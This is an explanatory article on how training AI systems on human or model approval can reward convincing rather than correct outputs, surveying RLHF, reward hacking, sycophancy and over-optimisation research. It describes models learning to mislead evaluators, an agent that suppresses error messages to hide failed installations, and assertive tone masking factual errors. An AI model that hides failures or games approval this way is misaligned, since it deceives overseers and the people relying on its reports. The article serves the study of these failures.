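# Training AI on fallible approval: convincingness, correctness and the disclosure of risks

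## Approval, correctness and the false-approval rate

Developers of AI systems often cannot write down in advance what a good output looks like, so they train their models on judgments of outputs. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to score highly on a reward derived from their judgments. RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and developers of large language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots and coding tools, still rely on it.

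An "evaluator" is the person or AI model that judges another model's outputs. Human evaluators make mistakes because they work quickly, some questions are beyond them, and a wrong answer can be well argued. A model trained to win approval might become right more often, or it might only seem right more often, and its training score rises either way. Counting approvals and correct outputs separately is necessary to tell whether such training makes outputs more convincing without making them more correct.

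### From human judgments to a training reward

RLHF starts with a model that can already answer questions. First, people judge the model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, then learns to imitate those judgments so that it can score new outputs without a person. Finally, the original model generates many outputs, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the original model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

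Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its earlier GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, and gave them between four and nine outputs for the same prompt to rank. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, with a preferred and a rejected output in each pair. The reward model gives every output a single number, r, and its training fits these numbers to the labelers' choices through the formula

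probability that labelers prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two outputs with equal scores have an even chance of winning, and a lead of one point corresponds to a chance of about 73%. In the last step the model's reward for an output is this score minus a penalty:

reward = r(output) − β × log(p_new(output) / p_old(output))

Here p_new is the probability the model in training assigns to the output, p_old is the probability the same model assigned to it before this step, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to its earlier way of writing. Without it, training tends to lead to over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the outputs falls.

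Neither formula has a term for whether the output is true. Correctness affects the result only as far as the labelers noticed it and gave it weight. Their preferences are also noisy. The labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and the reward model predicted their choices about 72% of the time. Disagreement need not mean that somebody was wrong, since more than half of the prompts asked for things like stories and ideas, where there may be no right answer. But even on factual questions, labelers may choose a wrong answer, because all the answers they compare may be wrong. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer is often better than the alternatives but not correct in any absolute sense.

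RLHF does not necessarily make models less truthful. On tasks where the output had to stay within the information supplied, such as summarising a document, Ouyang and colleagues report made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs, against 41% for GPT-3. Labelers can easily check a summary against its source, so training on their approval should also improve correctness on such tasks. However, labelers also identified the fabrications for this comparison, so the percentages exclude any they missed.

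RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. AI models have also taken over some of the judging from people, and nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest systems. Automatic checks make the evaluator's impression matter less, but much of what people want from an AI system, such as advice, analysis or a plan for next month, has no known correct answer to check against.

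### Correctness, human judgment and the proxy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards that are easy to confuse. The oracle reward, R\*, represents what the developers truly want, such as a working program or a correct answer. Establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, sometimes several per question, which costs too much for training at scale. The human reward, R^human, is the verdict that individual people give in practice, under time pressure and with the usual weaknesses, such as a preference for confident-sounding answers. The proxy reward, R^train, comes from a cheap automatic substitute for those people, usually a reward model. Training raises R^train directly, and any effect on the other two is indirect.

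Reward hacking means raising the training reward, R^train, without achieving what the developers wanted it to measure. A model can do this by exploiting a quirk that has nothing to do with human judgment. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model whose reward was ROUGE, which scores the overlap in wording between a summary and a reference text. The model earned high scores with barely readable summaries. Such failures are a nuisance, but a person who looks at the output sees that it is bad and can discard it.

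The problem is worse when the reward model has copied a human weakness. Suppose people approve arguments that cite statistics without looking the statistics up, and the reward model learns this habit from their judgments. Outputs with invented statistics then score well in training, and the person who inspects them tends to approve them too, so the inspection is no longer an independent check. Wen and colleagues use the term "U-Sophistry", or unintended sophistry, for cases where ordinary training leads a model to mislead evaluators without any developer intending it.

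It is fairly clear from the setup that training on a proxy for human approval could teach a model to win people's approval for wrong answers, but less clear that this happens in practice. The model is scored only by the proxy during training, never by the people who will later judge it, so whatever it learns has to carry over to them. Wen and colleagues themselves regard this as harder than fooling the proxy alone. Their experiment, in which approval rose while correctness barely moved, is the best-known evidence that the effect carries over, but other researchers dispute it.

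### Counting approvals in a hundred answers

A hypothetical example shows what such experiments have to measure. A model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, by a standard that does not depend on the evaluators' impressions. Evaluators approve or reject each answer without seeing that standard. The developers then train the model on approval and repeat the test with the same questions, and the model still gets 50 right.

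| Measure | How to compute it | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | right answers out of all answers | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Right answers approved | count | 40 | 42 |
| Wrong answers approved | count | 20 | 33 |
| Approval rate | approved answers out of all answers | 60% | 75% |
| False-approval rate | approved wrong answers out of all wrong answers | 40% | 66% |
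| Evaluator accuracy | right answers approved plus wrong answers rejected, out of all answers | 70% | 59% |
| Discrimination | approval rate for right answers minus approval rate for wrong ones | 40 points | 18 points |

A developer who looks only at the approval rate will report progress, from 60% to 75%. The model has not improved at all. How far off could the developer be? The approval rate depends on three things:

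approval rate = c × a + (1 − c) × f

where c is the share of answers that are right, a is the approval rate for right answers and f is the false-approval rate. The developer observes the left side only. If the developer assumes that the evaluators are as good as they were before training (a = 80%, f = 40%), then an approval rate of 75% implies that 87.5% of the answers are right. The true figure is 50%. Meanwhile anyone who relies on approved answers is worse off, because a third of them were wrong before training (20 of 60) and 44% are wrong after it (33 of 75).

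Real developers do rely on human approval. Ouyang and colleagues used labeler preference as their main measure of success, and Wen and colleagues observe that companies evaluate, train and advertise their models with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. Developers usually guard against a misleading metric by reading a few outputs themselves. This helps less here because developers are human evaluators too, and an argument that convinces the labelers may well convince them.

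The false-approval rate, which most papers call the false positive rate, shows damage that the approval rate doesn't show. But it can also mislead on its own, because it can rise even when evaluators are as able as before to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the evaluators in the second test had approved 45 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Their false-approval rate would have risen from 40% to 50%, but their accuracy would still be 70% and their discrimination still 40 points, because approval would have become easier to get for right and wrong answers alike. In the table, however, approval rises by 4 points for right answers and by 26 points for wrong ones. Convincingness, meaning how far an output raises the chance of approval whether or not it is correct, has grown mostly among the wrong answers.

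Evaluator accuracy can also be misleading when right answers are common. If 90 of 100 answers are right, an evaluator who approves everything is accurate 90% of the time but has a discrimination of zero. The 50–50 split in the example avoids this problem.

In the invented example, the model could have been right about the same 50 questions both times, but real training changes which questions a model gets wrong. If training removes the easy mistakes, the remaining mistakes are on harder questions, where evaluators would have done badly anyway, so the false-approval rate rises even though no output has become more persuasive. Wen and colleagues therefore compute the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out every question on which training changed a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse.

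Approval also needs a definition, since people are seldom simply for or against an answer. Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators how confident they were that an output was correct, in five steps from 0% to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as approval. An evaluator who moves from "unsure" to 75% therefore adds one approval to the count, just like an evaluator who moves from certain rejection to certain acceptance.

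### When the output is a plan

The same measures apply whenever an evaluator has to accept or reject a text, such as a plan of action, and someone can establish, at least in principle, whether the text was right. Suppose an AI system proposes to move a hospital's patient records to new servers over a weekend. It states in the proposal that the transfer has about a one in fifty chance of failing halfway, which would leave the wards without records for six hours. This is the proposal's risk disclosure, the statement of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. A hospital manager, or another AI system acting for the manager, reads the proposal and approves it or sends it back.

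Some researchers recommend arranging AI systems in this way for safety. Eric Drexler proposed the open agency model as an alternative to a single powerful AI system that forms its plans internally and carries them out itself. In his model, generative systems produce a range of proposals for each request, and people discard most of them. Independent critics compare the proposals and help to select one. Other systems then carry it out in small steps within a budget and a schedule, while separate monitoring guides revisions. In the companion essay *Role Architectures*, people choose between plans, and AI systems help by evaluating and explaining them.

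This arrangement is attractive because a plan has to exist outside the system that made it, in a form that others can read and criticise, whereas a unitary system could keep its plan internal. Drexler adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection, which would give a proposing system some incentive to explain its plans well. He also stresses that he is describing roles, and that a large and highly capable model could fill any of them, so the evaluator need not be as capable as the proposer.

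The arrangement depends heavily on the evaluator's ability to tell a sound proposal from one that reads well. If the proposing system has learned from approvals, its risk disclosures have helped determine which proposals were approved. An evaluator might reward the system for naming a danger that others overlooked, or might reject the plan because of that danger and approve a rival plan that disclosed less. Training on approval could therefore make an AI system's account of the risks more accurate, or it could make the account more convincing without making it more accurate.

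## Why training on approval can reward convincing errors

Simple algebra shows when a model in training gains more approval by making its wrong answers harder to catch than by getting more answers right. The algebra is an illustration, not a published result, and it leaves out most of what happens in real training.

### Two ways to raise the approval rate

The earlier formula for the approval rate is easier to use here with p for the share of right answers and q for the chance that evaluators catch a wrong one, while a is still the approval rate for right answers:

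approval rate = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If training turns a few wrong answers into right ones and the evaluators stay the same, each of those answers' chance of approval goes from 1 − q to a. The approval rate therefore rises by a − (1 − q) = a + q − 1, the evaluators' discrimination, for every unit increase in p. If training instead makes wrong answers harder to catch, it changes the verdict only on wrong answers, which make up 1 − p of the total. The approval rate then rises by 1 − p for every unit decrease in q.

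| Share right (p) | Right answers approved (a) | Wrong answers caught (q) | Gain from raising p by 0.1 | Gain from lowering q by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

Even when evaluators catch 60% of wrong answers, a model that is right half the time gains slightly more approval by disguising its errors than by correcting them. A model that is right 90% of the time has few errors to disguise, so it gains more by correcting them. If evaluators catch only 20% of wrong answers, they approve the other 80%, the same rate at which they approve right answers, and the model gains no approval by being right more often. If they catch only 10%, as might happen where a popular belief is false, they approve wrong answers more often than right ones, and training pushes correctness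 down.

Some changes raise the chance of approval for right and wrong answers alike. Suppose a confident tone adds 0.1 to that chance for every answer. The approval rate then rises by 0.1 whatever the value of p, a larger gain than any in the table.

The table compares steps of equal size, although one step may be far harder than another. A model may quickly learn to leave out its doubts while remaining unable to solve harder problems. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat this as a problem of effort, adapting an economic model in which an employer measures only some of an agent's tasks. They make five assumptions, including that resources are limited and that the evaluation covers only some aspects of quality, and prove that an optimised AI system then puts too little effort into the unevaluated aspects.

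Each change also reduces the reward for the other. As q falls, correctness is rewarded less. In the example, raising p by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the reward when evaluators catch 60% of errors, 0.02 when they catch 40% and nothing when they catch 20%. As p rises, there are fewer errors to disguise, so lowering q adds less to the reward. Whichever change is faster early in training may therefore remain the more rewarded one.

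Training on approval should improve correctness when evaluators can tell right answers from wrong ones and the model can find right answers without too much difficulty. It should improve only the presentation when evaluators cannot tell the difference or when right answers are out of the model's reach. Most real tasks probably fall in between, and training on them may improve both correctness and presentation.

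### Random mistakes and mistakes a model can exploit

Discrimination also decides the outcome in a more detailed analysis of training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study a grader that passes or fails each output and sometimes gets it wrong. The training method they analyse generates a group of answers to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If w is the share of wrong answers, they find that

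rate of change of w = −η × (J / σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate, σ is the spread of the rewards, and J is Youden's index, a statistician's name for discrimination. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, and a poor grader only slows this down. If J is zero there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over.

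Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small language model to write Python programs and corrupting the rewards at chosen rates. As predicted, accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for error. The best score on unit tests, which check a program automatically, was 0.892 when the grader passed 5% of bad programs and failed 5% of good ones. It was still 0.869 when both error rates were 30%, and 0.781 when they were 50%, where the grader's verdict carries no information. Most of these scores come from one training run each, and each is the highest point of its run, so small differences mean little.

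These results are encouraging for training with imperfect graders, but only if the graders' mistakes are random. In both experiments the researchers set the error rates themselves, and a model cannot learn to cause random mistakes. Real graders make more systematic mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that AI judges tend to give credit for wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers often reject correct ones that have an unexpected form. If an AI judge gives that credit because a solution sounds confident, the model can learn to sound confident, and then q falls during training. Rad and colleagues accept that the error rates may drift as the model changes. Their equation still gives the direction at any moment, but a grader's J might not stay positive.

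*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains when training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users even when they are wrong. When training changes a model only slightly, a behaviour becomes more or less common roughly in proportion to its covariance with the reward, a measure of how the two vary together. For prompts that contain a false claim, this means sycophancy grows if the reward model, on average, scores agreement above correction. This can happen even if evaluators do not want sycophancy, because a slight bias towards it in their judgments is enough once the reward model has learned it.

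### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Evaluators may also miss an error because what they are shown doesn't include it. For instance, a person who asks an AI system to install software might read a short log of the result and never examine the computer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF under this condition, which it calls partial observability.

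In their model, the evaluator compares two records of what an AI system did. The evaluator forms a belief from each record about what happened, calculates the expected value under that belief, and usually prefers the record with the higher value. The choice probabilities follow the same formula as for a reward model, with these expected values in place of the reward model's scores. But standard RLHF treats the choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore favours the system whose work looks best to the evaluator, even if another system's work is better.

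For any way of behaving, then, there is a true value, J, and an apparent value, J_obs, both averaged over many attempts. On a single attempt the evaluator may overestimate the result or underestimate it. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two faults, each relative to some reference behaviour:

- Deceptive inflation: the evaluator's average overestimation is higher than under the reference behaviour, and so is the apparent value.
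- Overjustification: the evaluator's average underestimation is lower than under the reference behaviour, but so is the true value.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Overjustification may seem odd because it involves telling the evaluator something true. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan the next step.

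Their main theorem assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation. Take a behaviour that is truly best but does not look best, and another that looks best but is not truly best. The theorem states that the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first. The proof rests on an identity:

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

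The behaviour that looks best has at least as high an apparent value as the behaviour that is actually best, but a lower true value. Its apparent value minus its true value is therefore larger, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally, in which case the log shows any error, or add a command that suppresses error messages. The user dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5. If the log has no message about CUDA, the user doesn't know whether the agent stopped after installing the drivers or tried to install CUDA, failed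 and hid the error.

The two cases in the table differ in how likely the CUDA installation is to succeed and in how strongly the user suspects a hidden failure when the log shows nothing.

| What the agent does | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value (10% success, 90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
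| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation is equally likely to succeed or fail and the user is 50% suspicious, the agent should try it and log any error. But hiding errors looks better to the user (4.5 versus 3.5), so RLHF teaches the agent to hide them, which is called deceptive inflation. A hidden failure has a true value of −5, but the user rates the silent log at −2 because they think the agent may simply have stopped.

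If s is the probability the user assigns to a silent log hiding a failure, the user values a silent log at 1 − 6s and a visible failure at −4. The two are equal when s is 5/6, so honest logging gets the higher rating only if the user is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The threshold is lower if users mind hidden failures more.

Greater suspicion can also do harm. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a user who is 90% suspicious interprets silence about CUDA as a cover-up, so RLHF teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail and to log the failure. This is called overjustification, because the agent gives up 3.5 points of true value to show the user that it has nothing to hide.

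Lang and colleagues confirmed the threshold in simulations that used a program in place of the user, so the results check their mathematics but aren't evidence about how people read logs. They acknowledge that their evaluator is unrealistic, since real people don't calculate expected values over everything that might have happened. But they consider the assumption generous and expect the problem to be at least as bad in practice.

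The mismatch would disappear if evaluators knew exactly how the system behaves and interpreted what they saw correctly, because J_obs would then equal J. Economists' theories of voluntary disclosure also depend on how people interpret silence. Another possible remedy is to build the evaluator's beliefs into the training method. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF went wrong, this led to the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attributed one of those to luck. It failed in the fourth, which had 50% success and 50% suspicion. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the user prefers one to the other.

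### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Approval is a measure of correctness, and a reward model's score is a measure of approval, so training may go wrong at either step. Researchers have studied the second step far more closely because they can do so without human evaluators.

In theory, nearly every imperfect measure can be exploited. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of rewards unhackable if raising one can never lower the other. If a system can behave in any way, including at random, a pair can meet this condition only if one of the rewards is constant. This result shows that harmful changes exist among all possible behaviours, but not that training will find them. If the system can choose from only a finite number of behaviours,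 useful unhackable pairs always exist.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested what happens when training optimises for an imperfect measure. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of the 100,000 comparisons that the gold model labelled. They then optimised outputs against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

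They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. To measure how far the outputs had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the log ratio that appears in the RLHF penalty. With d as its square root, these curves fitted the gold score:

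best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β the later loss. The proxy score keeps rising, but the gold score peaks and then falls. In the best-of-n case, the peak comes at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is lost. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and its predictions still held when they tested them with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher.

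Part of the shortfall is noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus an independent random error, and the gold score and the error follow bell curves with the same spread. Selecting outputs with high proxy scores then selects equally for real quality and for errors that raise the score, so only half of the apparent gain is real. This noise alone would never make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any that the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length helps.

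The KL penalty is the usual protection against this, but in their experiments it had only the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the protection also depends on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors. If such errors are rare enough, weakening the penalty can make the model much more useful. If they are more common, some models can reach arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original. In the reward models they tested, extreme errors seemed to be rare enough to avoid this problem.

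Later work extended the curves and made them more useful for planning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds, with GPT-4 as the judge, that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) finds that a well-tuned KL penalty keeps training stable, but that how far a model can safely move varies with its size.

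Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Roughly,

best achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. The reasoning is that optimisation resembles picking the best of many random draws, and the best draw improves very slowly as their number grows. Developers should therefore let K grow in step with log M. If they allow less, they forgo some of the possible gain, and if they allow more, they risk over-optimisation. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns: when data is the limit, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raise the ceiling by only about 40%.

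Aouad and colleagues checked the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, but a curve in plain log M explained 99.0%. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. They tested only selecting and reweighting existing outputs, and left human preferences and training the model itself to future work.

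Gold reward models are fallible. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses one that agreed with human preferences 75.2% of the time. Even a gold model that copied human judgment perfectly would repeat people's mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' terms, the gold model stands for R^human, the verdict people give in practice, and nothing in these experiments stands for R\*, what the developers want. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. They give the example of a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model that copied the judgment of the people it fooled would have given it a high score.

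Usual remedies such as early stopping, a KL limit and a larger reward model help keep the proxy close to the evaluators' judgments, but correctness might already be falling while the gold score is still rising. More comparisons from the same people make the reward model reproduce their mistakes more faithfully. In Lang and colleagues' example, the agent learns to hide errors even with unlimited comparisons.

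### The size of the effect

None of this shows how large the effect is in practice. The algebra takes a and q as given, and its result changes completely between q = 0.6 and q = 0.2. Lang and colleagues' theorem would hold even if the evaluator overestimated the results only slightly, and they chose the point values in their example. The over-optimisation curves come from measurements, but with an AI model in the evaluator's place.

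To estimate the effect, researchers need to know how often people approve right and wrong answers on a given task, and how much training changes those rates. Wen and colleagues tried to measure this directly, but others dispute their experiment. Even a sound measurement would apply only to the task and evaluators studied. A programmer with an hour to test a short script may have a q near 1, but the same programmer may not when given three minutes to test a long script.

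## How raters judge assertive and cautious answers

Without training a model, researchers can measure how often people approve right and wrong answers. They take outputs from existing models, vary the tone or the content, and compare people's verdicts with a more reliable standard. These studies show which human habits a reward model might copy, though not what a model would learn from the verdicts.

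### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

Developers often ask people for a single score or preference per output. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined what goes into that score. Their prompts asked for summaries of news articles, product descriptions based on a specification, and answers to how-to questions from the website wikiHow. Four language models responded, and the datasets' reference texts for the same prompts served as a fifth set, making 900 outputs in all. One group of crowdworkers checked each output for ten types of error:

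- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting beyond a chatbot's scope, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- ignoring the required format or length
- irrelevance
- factual errors
- inconsistency with the request, such as misreporting the article
- self-contradiction

A separate group, who never saw this list, scored the outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

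Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the request lowered it much less. Four types had no weight, but they were also the rarest, at under 1% of outputs, so this doesn't mean that people are indifferent to harmful content.

The instructions suggest that many of the people who gave only overall scores didn't notice factual errors, rather than noticing them and not caring. They only had to imagine being the user and say how happy they would be with the response, while the error checkers had to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The error checkers also gave overall scores, and for almost every type of error, their scores were more closely related to the errors. So people seem to give errors more weight when they have been asked to look for them.

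However, the crowdworkers' general impression of an output still affected their judgments when they were looking for errors. As an attention test, Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that the same model had written for a different prompt. These outputs were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, yet the crowdworkers marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. The researchers suspect that people quickly decide whether a response is good or bad, and that this first impression affects their other answers.

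### Changing the tone with hidden instructions

To test whether a confident tone can hide errors, Hosking and colleagues gave the models extra instructions that the crowdworkers couldn't see. One instruction was to respond cautiously and uncertainly, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another was to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well. Two more were to use simple or complex language, and a baseline had no extra instruction. For this experiment, the researchers dropped the reference texts and added Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, which brought the total to 1,500 outputs. Separate groups of crowdworkers marked errors, scored overall quality, and rated how assertive and complex each output was.

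The instructions could also change how many errors the models actually made, so the three authors carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves to set an expert standard. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, experts | Ratio | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, experts | Ratio |
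|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 | 8.5% | 14.6% | 0.58 |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 | 5.0% | 15.2% | 0.33 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 | 2.6% | 19.3% | 0.13 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.20 | 4.1% | 16.7% | 0.25 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 0.24 | 2.4% | 10.2% | 0.24 |

Experts found twice as many factual errors in the assertive outputs as in the cautious ones, while crowdworkers found less than a third as many. Complexity made little difference to the ratio between the two groups' counts.

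The ratio is closer to a ceiling on q, the share of errors that evaluators catch, than to q itself, because some of the crowdworkers' marks may be false alarms. If the crowdworkers caught only a fifth of the factual errors in the cautious outputs, as in the baseline, that would account for 2.5 of the 7.1 percentage points. The other 4.6 points would be false alarms, on about 5% of the correct outputs. The table is therefore compatible with a cautious tone making people more suspicious in general without making them any better at finding errors. The ceiling is more informative for the assertive outputs, where the crowdworkers caught at most about 9% of the factual errors, which implies a false-approval rate above 90%.

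These figures are rough for other reasons too. The crowdworkers judged all the outputs, but the experts judged only the subset of 300. If that subset was split evenly, each instruction had 60 outputs, or fewer without the refusals, so the expert rates are based on about 14 assertive outputs with factual errors, 12 baseline ones and 6 cautious ones. The difference between 14 and 12 could easily be chance. Hosking and colleagues also combined several crowdworkers' verdicts on each output by majority, so an error that only one person noticed was not counted. They concede that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased.

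The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. When Hosking and colleagues asked one model how to make sloe gin, the assertive version opened with "Sure!" and gave a recipe. The cautious version included a disclaimer about limited knowledge of sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong, which probably explains why the experts found fewer errors in them.

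Still, the main pattern doesn't depend on the instructions. When Hosking and colleagues grouped all the outputs by how assertive they seemed to readers, the crowdworkers again found fewer errors in the more assertive ones. The crowdworkers found repetition in 1.2% of the assertive outputs, while the experts found it in 10.5%. Spotting repetition takes no special knowledge, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain the gap. Haste probably played a part. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 for checking two outputs and typically made more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on the pair.

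### Assertiveness and perceived quality

More assertive outputs also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. A confident tone may raise the score, but people may equally perceive a good answer as assertive because it is good. The wording of the question, "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", makes the second explanation more likely, since a correct, well-argued answer should be persuasive.

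The hidden instructions give better evidence about cause and effect because the researchers chose them. Cautious outputs scored lowest, and assertive ones scored slightly higher than the baseline. However, the sloe gin example suggests that the cautious outputs lost points partly because they were less useful. Still, the experiment shows that an instruction to sound confident can make output seem better without making it more accurate.

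Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that RLHF had already had this effect. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B was more assertive than the other models, including Cohere's Command 52B. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without reinforcement learning. But the two models also differ in size, training data and developer, and both learned from human judgments in some form. Hosking and colleagues call the result preliminary and recommend repeating the comparison with equivalent base models. Still, Command 52B shows that a model can receive good scores without being especially assertive.

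### Agreement with the user

People may also approve an answer because it agrees with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train its models. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression on these differences correctly predicted which response the crowdworker had preferred in 71.3% of new comparisons, about as good as a large reward model trained on the same data.

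Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer was preferred, although its rank varied with the set-up. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points. Favouring both truth and agreement becomes a problem when the user is wrong.

A good answer should agree with the user when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore took into account whether the user's claim was valid. An AI grader, which matched human judgments in about 92% of test cases, rated how far each response agreed with the user. They examined the dataset from Anthropic, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in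 which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +10.6 points | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak. In all three datasets, the two responses most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference is also for agreement with valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback doesn't simply teach models to flatter. They add that a dataset full of valid claims might reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree more in general.

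The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters judge responses to their own prompts. They strongly preferred agreement with invalid claims about morality or relationships, and their overall preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. In the Anthropic dataset, where crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests, that preference fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points. The difference may be because people find it harder to reward a correction when the mistake is their own, but the datasets also differ in their instructions and in the models compared.

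People can also prefer a wrong answer that doesn't flatter them. For each of 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues paired a response that corrected it and explained why it was false with one that convincingly endorsed it. To find a convincing endorsement, they generated 4,096 responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers who did not hold the misconception judged each pair, and they could not look anything up. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

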